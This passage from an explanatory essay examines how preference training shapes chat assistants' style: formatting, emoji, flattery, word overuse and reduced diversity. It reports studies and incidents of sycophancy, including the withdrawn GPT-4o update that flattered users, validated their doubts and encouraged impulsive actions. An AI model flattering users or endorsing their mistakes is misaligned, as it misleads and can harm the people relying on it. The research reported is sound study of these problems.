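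Moonshot describes this as a possible effect and doesn't say how large it is. The rubrics' effect would be hard to isolate because Moonshot also cut off and penalised responses that exceeded a token limit. It first taught K2 to judge using existing preference data, so K2 may have picked up earlier raters' preferences, and K2 could weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgement. Moonshot has since released newer models, including the one described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

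By 2026, language models were writing rubrics as well as applying them. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model plays several experts, each of whom turns a question and a sample response into yes-or-no criteria, and another prompt merges the lists. One expert, a linguist, looks at clarity, flow and whether the language suits its audience. The linguist's prompt also distinguishes hedging that masks uncertainty from appropriate caution. With this method, the style that gets rewarded depends partly on which experts the developers include.

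Other rubrics hardly address prose. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) assesses coding agents on 24 features that models proposed and human experts revised. The features about the agent's behaviour concern actions such as skipping tests or ignoring instructions. A reward based on such features does not directly encourage a policy to change its tone, although the policy may still pick up stylistic habits that happen to accompany good work.

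Developers want criteria that judges can apply consistently. *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents doing office work, compared eight rubrics written by a language model with four written by experts. Judges agreed more when they used the experts' rubrics, by 0.15 on kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' rubrics asked about visible events, such as whether the agent created a certain file before starting on the components. A vaguer rubric might ask whether the agent planned well. The experts also wrote fewer rubrics, so the gain may not be due to their knowledge.

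*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) builds the same requirement into an automatic procedure for agents. A model reads reports of failed and successful runs and proposes criteria that a judge can observe and that would distinguish the two groups. If an existing criterion applies to nearly every run, the model replaces it with a sharper one or ignores it. This should remove uninformative criteria, but a feature can separate successes from failures without causing the success. Reward models came to overrate length in this way. The prompt guards against this to some extent by instructing the model to identify what action would have prevented each failure.

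Requiring observable criteria for judging prose would favour some aspects of style over others. Judges will agree more on whether a reply opens with a compliment or contains a list than on whether its tone suits a grieving reader. Copying was also easy to check in 2019, and a rubric with high agreement could repeat the mistake of rewarding a feature because it is easy to check, this time with a different feature.

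### Would other raters produce another style?

Different groups of raters prefer different outputs. OpenAI's raters reversed their view of summaries that copied the openings of Reddit posts between 2019 and 2020, and crowdworkers and researchers disagreed most about factual errors when the wording was assertive. In both cases, the groups differed in training, time and motivation, but probably not much in taste.

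Which individuals are in a pool seems to matter less. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model became no more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, between 71% and 90% of the raters made more mistakes on the tuned model's outputs, depending on the task and reward, so the result didn't depend on a few easily misled raters. Neither finding is strong evidence about style, because a reward model's preference for lists or long answers can change while its accuracy stays the same.

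Raters' culture and education could matter too. Of the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey for the 2020 project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree. Stiennon and colleagues argue that the people a model affects should be among its raters, but they don't report whether these groups preferred different summaries. None of the experiments above tested this directly, which would mean giving two pools of raters the same outputs and instructions, training a policy on each pool's choices and comparing how the two policies write.

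Such a test would need a lot of data, because a difference too small to notice among raters can become large after tuning. In the earlier example, raters choosing lists 53% of the time was enough to raise the share of replies with lists from 8% to 49%. Researchers would need more than 4,000 comparisons of a list with prose from each pool of raters to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a pool with that preference from one with no preference, at the usual 5% significance level.

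## Which changes of format and tone appear in chat assistants?

The summarisation projects could show only part of what preference training does to style, because a 48-token summary of a Reddit post has no room for headings or compliments. Chat assistants write longer replies addressed to the person who asked, so their format and tone can change more. Researchers study these changes by counting features in tuned models' replies, scoring matched replies with a reward model, and analysing which replies people vote for. The results sometimes differ, because a reward model may give higher scores for a feature that people dislike, and tuning may not make every feature that raises the score more common.

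A chat assistant asked how to keep basil fresh might answer, "Trim the stems and stand the basil in a glass of water on the counter." Preference training could change the style of this answer in several ways without making it more useful.

### Lists, headings and bold

With heavier formatting, the same answer might look like this:

> **Keeping basil fresh**
> - **Trim** the stems.
> - **Stand** the basil in a glass of water.
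> - **Leave** the glass on the counter.

Very little preference data is enough to make a reward model favour this layout. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with a dataset of 71,600 pairs, removed the examples that contained the format they were studying, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred and rejected replies had the same content but only the preferred one had the format. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of replies that differed only in format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted reply about half the time.

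| Biased pairs added | Chose the version with a list | Chose the version with bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest addition, 0.14%, is about 100 pairs in 71,600. Ordinary preference data probably has a weaker effect per pair. These pairs isolated the format and always favoured it, and filtering removed any examples that might have contradicted them. The percentages measure only how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much.

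Zhang and colleagues also tuned policies, starting with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already used lists and bold text often. DPO made both more common with each of the four reward models they tried. One of the four was trained without added pairs, so filtering formatted replies out of the preference data did not stop the growth. In a second experiment, which started with a model that used less formatting, PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new replies both increased formatting more than ordinary DPO did. Added pairs made up at least 1.4% of the training data for the biased reward models in these runs, so the results for smaller amounts apply only to reward models.

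### Format on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry model. In August 2024 its operators introduced an adjustment for style, which they explain in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It extends the length adjustment that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries:

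log-odds that A beats B = q_A − q_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here q is again a model's strength, and the four z terms compare the two replies in length, headers, bold elements and lists, each weighted by its own coefficient γ. Before normalisation, each comparison has the same form:

z = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

Replies of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ by 0.33, while replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02.

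In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If two models are equally strong, an advantage of one normalised unit in length raises a reply's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists raises it to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer replies tend to contain more lists. Much of the voters' apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for longer replies, or for their content.

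The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for format | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth on the overall leaderboard after the full adjustment. On hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third.

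Like length control for summaries, the adjustment can remove credit for better content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step working, which can make an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better.

### Emoji and exclamation marks

A more excitable version of the basil answer would be "Trim the stems and pop your basil in a glass of water! 🌿✨".

Reward models vary far more in their preference for emoji than in their preference for bold text. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, chose the version with emoji 87% of the time. Across six openly available preference models, the rates ranged from 15% to 97% for emoji and from 29% to 78% for exclamation marks. An assistant's use of emoji may therefore depend on which reward model its developers chose. Zhang and colleagues also found that Google's Gemma models used more emoji than the Llama and Mistral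 models they compared.

The same team looked at about 50,000 Arena votes and found that people did not share GPT-4's preference for emoji. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning replies and 15.8% of losing ones, but the winning replies were also about 20% longer, and length alone might explain the difference.

In April 2025, Arena added emoji counts and tone to its regression. It used a Gemini model to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A positive tone also had a strong effect in the regression, which takes each model's strength into account and so allows for the possibility that better models are more cheerful. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot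 to mock them.

### The Llama 4 entry of April 2025

Developers can tune a model directly for these votes. Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertising an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. The Maverick model that Meta released for download was a different one.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and adding the downloadable version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's replies in those comparisons as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

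Meta told reporters that the entry was a chat-optimised version and that the company was testing several versions. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Patel in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. Patel said the released version ranked 35th.

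The experimental version fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for format, emoji and tone, so style probably accounts for part of its high rank. Neither Meta's announcement nor Zuckerberg's remarks explain how the training of the two versions differed, so it is impossible to say how large that part is.

Developers can also raise a score by testing many versions and releasing the one that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of 2 million Arena votes, argues that Arena let a few favoured companies do this under an undisclosed policy. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test variants, subject to capacity. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

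Arena's estimate covers only the advantage from lucky votes. If voters really prefer a cheerful tone, the most cheerful variant will keep its lead among new voters, and this will appear on the leaderboard as an improvement in the model. Choosing among variants this way resembles best-of-N sampling, with the public in place of the reward model. Arena's April 2026 policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public.

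### How often do reward models and people disagree?

When people vote between whole replies, their choices depend on style and on everything else that differs between the replies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from the rest by having GPT-4o rewrite replies to add one feature at a time. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature, and the team compared the two rewrites. Comparing two rewrites meant that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the team compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

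| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Pairs on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and other structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Less than about 44% |
| Flattery and agreement | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |

The team shows the disagreement on length only in a chart, so the limit of 44% comes from subtracting the other figures from the overall average of 39.4%.

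People liked structure as much as the reward models did, so a reward model's preference for lists isn't simply a mistake. It becomes a problem when a policy uses lists for everything, including replies that would read better as prose. The 12.6% disagreement rate also makes people and reward models look more alike than they are. If each had chosen the structured version about 90% of the time regardless of content, they would have disagreed on only about 19% of pairs.

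The reward models failed more clearly on jargon. They disagreed with people on slightly more than the roughly 49% of pairs expected if their choices were unrelated, given how often the models and people each chose jargon. The models therefore could not predict when people would accept technical language. They may have learned to favour it from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one reply contained jargon, raters had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. Technical terms in real replies may come with more expert content, but the rewriting added only the terms.

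For flattery and length, the human judgements are too noisy to support firm conclusions. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so judges choosing at random between two replies would average 75%. Agreement was 74.1% for flattery and 71.9% for length, compared with 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. A reward model that disagrees with such a majority on 40.6% of pairs may be departing from choices that three other people would not have made.

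### Flattery and agreement

Suppose a user writes, "I keep my basil in the fridge. That's best, right?" A plain reply would be "The cold usually turns basil black, so the counter is better." A flattering one would be "Great instinct! The fridge is a smart way to keep herbs fresh." The second reply is friendlier but leaves out the correction. Researchers use "sycophancy" for both flattery and agreement with a user's mistakes.

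*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is the best-known early study. It found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of task, such as giving feedback on a user's argument. In the preference data examined, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In 2026 tests by Shapira and colleagues, reward models favoured endorsing a user's mistake on roughly a third of prompts, which suggests that the problem has lasted.

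Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that using language models as raters can be a source of flattery. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the four reward models slightly less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The flattery in these pairs was mild because the team had told GPT-4o not to be "over the top". People might have liked stronger flattery less. They also judged only single replies, so the study didn't test how they would feel after weeks of compliments.

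### Why OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

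OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

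A modest change in weights could have this effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.6 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the total score by 0.12. If the main signal's weight falls to 70%, flattery raises the total by 0.04, so training begins to encourage it.

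OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The problem got through testing partly because none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. OpenAI measured that response with thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal and could favour flattery too. OpenAI has since said that it will add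 tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user tests look good.

### Confident wording

An assistant might change "The basil should last about a week, though a warm room will shorten that" to "The basil will last a week." The second version is shorter and easier to act on, but it leaves out a condition that could make it wrong.

Hosking and colleagues found that raters often overlook errors in assertive text, but there is less evidence that tuning makes assistants more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats expressed confidence as a possible reward-model bias, alongside length, style and sycophancy. Yet in its experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning left expressed confidence at its starting level. Meta had already post-trained the model, so the experiments would not show any earlier increase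 in confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also measured a related trait, an affirmative tone. GPT-4 Turbo chose the affirmative version of a reply 89% of the time, but the six open preference models chose it between 21% and 85% of the time. In Arena votes, 7.3% of winning replies and 6.5% of losing ones had this tone. Winning replies were also longer, which could explain this gap too.

### Vague but safe answers

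A vague version of the basil answer would be "Several factors affect how long herbs stay fresh, including moisture, temperature and handling." This is true, but the user still wouldn't know what to do with the basil. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise such statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. The factual-consistency reward for news summaries similarly led the policy to replace some details with vaguer ones.

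The reward models scored the vague version of a reply higher in about 61% of pairs, while people usually preferred the specific one. Most of the questions were about language-processing research, and the human judges were three of the researchers, who knew the field well enough to notice missing detail. Less knowledgeable raters might have been more impressed by a vague answer that mentions everything.

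Layout may also have affected this result. In the team's published example, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled topics such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". The same reward models chose structured replies nearly 90% of the time, so both the labels and the breadth of the answer may have influenced their choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model with these reward models, so their results don't show whether the preference would make an assistant's answers vaguer.

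## Why do tuned models repeat the same words and write alike?

A reward can favour a single word as well as a layout or a tone. In the best-documented case, ChatGPT began to mention goblins for no obvious reason, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to one reward signal. Outside researchers have a harder time explaining why chatbots overuse "delve" or keep telling the same joke, because they can usually compare only finished models.

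### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it looked into complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked the investigators to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 used them even more.

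A second investigation found that most of the goblin mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality, a style that ChatGPT users could select. Its instructions described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response in other styles.

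The instructions partly explain the playfulness, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher. This percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how often the words raised an output's score or by how much.

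OpenAI applied this reward only in Nerdy training, but mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. If both rates tripled, for instance, 80 mentions per 10,000 Nerdy responses would become 240, and one mention per 10,000 other responses would become three. The same network produces responses in every style, so a habit it learns under one set of instructions can carry over to the rest.

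Reusing outputs as training data could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI puts some of the text its models write during reinforcement learning into the examples for supervised fine-tuning. If that text mentions goblins, the next round of training makes goblins more likely, and more of them appear in the text available for reuse. The supervised data for GPT-5.5 had many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, but that most mentions of frogs were relevant.

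Because of this loop, a habit can outlast the reward that encouraged it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did when the personality was off. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. As a stopgap, it also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full.

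OpenAI explains how the habit grew but not what started it. A reward can only amplify words that a model already uses sometimes, and OpenAI says the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. OpenAI also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins. It doesn't say that human raters produced this reward, and a language model may have scored the outputs against a description of the personality instead. The case is good evidence that a reward for one style can spread a word through all of a model's writing, but it doesn't show that people prefer writing that mentions goblins.

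### Do raters prefer words like "delve"?

Scientists noticed soon after ChatGPT's release that words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" had become much more common in research papers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether preference training causes models to overuse such words. They compared the pretrained model Llama 3.2-3B Base with Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, which Meta had trained further, partly with DPO. Both models continued the same 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The abstracts were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Each model wrote more than 2 million words, and the table shows how often some of the words appeared per million:

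| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (as a verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |

The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,300%, but the base model used the word only about once, so the percentage could easily have been half or double that. "Radar" rose by about 2,600% because several abstracts were about radar and the Instruct model kept to the subject. The overall pattern is more reliable than these individual figures. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the scientists had in the real second halves of the abstracts. These words include 28 of 32 that earlier studies had found language models overuse.

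The text used in pretraining can't explain the difference between the two models, because the Instruct model started from the base model. But besides preference training, Meta's further training included supervised examples, safety training and practice with tools. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, since nobody has shown that the other steps make a model overuse words. They then tested whether people prefer text that contains the words on their list.

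For this experiment, the Instruct model wrote 500 short abstracts on each of 50 topics. The researchers discarded any that contained one of the 21 best-known "AI words", including "delve", because readers might recognise and react against them. From the rest, they selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length, in which one abstract had many of the remaining words on the list and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% of the participants were from Africa. Many failed the attention checks or answered too fast, so only 4,039 of a possible 8,000 judgements remained.

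Participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time, which suggests a preference for those words but doesn't establish one. Juzek and Ward report that a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but their test assumes that all the judgements are independent, when each person judged up to 20 pairs and about 135 people judged each pair. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but the margin calculated from its figures is about 3 points either way, so the true share could be 50%. They report strong significance for this model because they compare 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%.

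Even this slight preference could matter, since at β = 0.05 it would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about seven. But it wouldn't explain "nuanced", the word whose use grew most. Participants chose the version with more listed words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the experiment, and suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off, as "delve" does.

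Another theory is that raters favour these words because they are more common in their regional English. Juzek and Ward note that follow-up work has not substantiated this. Their own experiment can't confirm or rule it out, because it had no participants from Britain or the United States for comparison. They also point out that raters tend to be young and that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Raters may therefore just be ahead of a wider change in English. Or the task may be responsible, because people skimming an unfamiliar text may take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality.

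### Which words and grammar become more common after tuning?

Tuned models sound alike in more than their pet words. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) also compared models' grammar with people's. They collected 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and podcast transcripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text, had each model write 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with the human author's next 500 words. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

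The team counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to distinguish kinds of writing. The table shows some of the largest differences for GPT-4o, with a short example of each feature:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left, slamming the door." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied is obvious." | 2.6 times |
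| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "hope and despair" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that doesn't name who acted | "The window was broken." | About half |

The tuned Llama models also overused participial clauses and nouns of this kind, though usually less than GPT-4o did. The base models were much closer to human writing on most features. Bigger models were no more human in style than smaller ones.

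Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its outputs. The larger tuned Llama model used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did and "camaraderie" 24 times as often. These words would suit a novel, but the models used them in every genre. The base models also overused some odd words, but for a different reason. The smaller one overused "Deborah" mainly because a single output repeated the name 308 times.

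But tuned models don't all sound the same. Reinhart and colleagues used the 66 features to train a classifier to distinguish the human texts and those of the six models. The classifier was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. GPT-4o and the tuned Llama models share some habits but remain recognisably different. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of English and Czech, concludes that there is no single "AI language".

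Reinhart and colleagues argue that the unusual style comes from training after pretraining, since the base models show much less of it. They had no untuned version of GPT-4o to compare, and their Llama comparison can't separate the effects of supervised training from those of preference training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) supports the broader conclusion, because the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall.

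Later training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, while the Instruct version used none in about 9,200. Formatting marks fell from 28 to 5. The sample is only ten essays per model, but the result suggests that we shouldn't attribute every familiar chatbot habit to tuning in general. In the small Gemma model discussed earlier, preference training instead strengthened features that control em dashes.

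When people ask a model to revise their work, its style can replace theirs. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked for minimal edits to essays cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56% and raised the number of adjectives by 40% to 87%. When people revised the essays themselves, they typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. The study did not compare these models with base models, so it can't show which stage of training is responsible.

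### Do tuned models give the same answer every time?

A model can give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a question, or give similar answers to different questions. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both kinds of repetition on the Reddit summarising task. They tuned models on OpenAI's comparisons using PPO, with β at 0.05, and measured them against the supervised baselines.

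For each of 500 posts, a model wrote 16 summaries. The team measured variety within each set of 16, then compared one summary from each post. It used three measures:

- Wording is the share of word sequences, from one to five words long, that are distinct, with a correction for length.
- Meaning is 1 minus the average similarity between summaries, which another network calculates from what they say.
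- Logic is higher when summaries contradict each other more and imply each other less.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Tuning greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The logic measure showed no meaningful change.

The team repeated the experiment with five models from Meta's older OPT family, trained on different parts of the Reddit data. These are the results for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

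| Measure | Summaries of one post, before and after RLHF | Summaries of different posts, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79, then 0.07 | 0.87, then 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45, then 0.06 | 0.73, then 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06, then −1.54 | 0.32, then 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for variety of wording, so the tuned OPT model's score means it was writing almost the same summary of a post every time. Yet its summaries of different posts remained as varied as the baseline's. For the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, the score for variety of wording across posts fell from 0.86 to 0.69. Using the same phrase in summaries of different posts would lower this score, so repeated phrases may have been a bigger problem in the smallest model.

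Selecting outputs with a reward model doesn't necessarily make them less varied. When the reward model picked the best of 16 baseline LLaMA summaries for each post, the selected summaries were about as varied across posts in wording and meaning as ordinary baseline summaries, or more varied. The reward model's ranking alone therefore can't explain why the tuned policy's summaries vary less across posts.

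When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied and generally worse, even though a stronger penalty should preserve more of the baseline's variety. They don't explain why. As with the comparisons of PPO and best-of-N, training may not have reached the policy that the formula describes.

The results may not apply to longer answers. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspect that their measures, which work best on texts of about a sentence, were unsuited to the task. A lack of variety also matters less to someone who needs one good summary of a post than to someone who wants several different ideas for a story.

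### Do people prefer typical text?

Raters might reduce variety by favouring text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent this preference as an extra term in the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is how good the response really is, and π_base is its probability under a pretrained model, which is higher for more predictable text. If α is positive, people prefer the more typical of two equally good responses.

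The team estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5. However, equally correct responses can differ in other ways. Predictable responses may also be clearer, in which case part of α would measure a reasonable preference.

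Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ · e^( r_true(x,y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

An exponent above 1 widens the gaps between probabilities. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the pretrained model produces one twice as often as the other. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent γ is 6.7, and the tuned model produces the likelier joke about 104 times as often. This would happen even if the reward model predicted the raters perfectly, because it would also learn their preference for typical text.

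But this calculation probably overstates the effect on longer texts. The team estimated α from log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If α applies to the average per token, the exponent γ is 6.7 only for a response one token long. For a response of 100 tokens, γ is about 1.06, and the 2:1 ratio hardly changes.

A preference for typical text could help to explain why a model tells everyone the same joke, but it also can't explain why tuned models overuse words like "tapestry" and "goblin". These words are rare in people's writing, and base models don't obviously overuse them either. The overuse must come from something else, such as a reward that happens to favour these words.

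Tuned models haven't necessarily lost the ability to write anything else. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that, asked five times for a joke about coffee, told the same one each time. The coffee had filed a police report because it "got mugged". When the team asked for five jokes with their probabilities in one request, the model gave five different ones. It tried this method on several current models and scored the variety of their responses from 0 to 100:

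| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Several responses at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Several responses with their probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement for jokes came from asking for several at once, and also asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes less well. The models could still produce varied jokes, so tuning mainly changed what they wrote when asked for only one.

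### Can measures of variety mislead?

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured variety only among outputs that were good enough to use, because random characters are varied but useless. The study compared base, supervised and preference-tuned versions of Llama models on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. A program counted as usable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test, and two programs counted as different if their results differed.

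An example with invented numbers shows why this changes the comparison. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run, and those 20 do 18 different things. After tuning, 80 of 100 run, and they do 48 different things. The share of working programs that do something new falls from 90% to 60%, but a user has 48 different programs to choose from instead of 18.

Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. When they compared only working programs, those from preference-tuned models were less varied, but the tuned models wrote so many more working programs that their usable variety was higher overall. The tuned models also had more usable variety in stories, but GPT-4.1 mini judged both the quality and the similarity of the stories, so a bias towards the tuned models' style could have inflated their scores. The programming result doesn't depend on such a judge.

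Even if we counted only good outputs, the largest OPT summariser that Kirk and colleagues tested would show little diversity, because 16 nearly identical summaries amount to about one, however good they are. Counting only good outputs matters most where the untuned model often fails, as base models do at writing programs.

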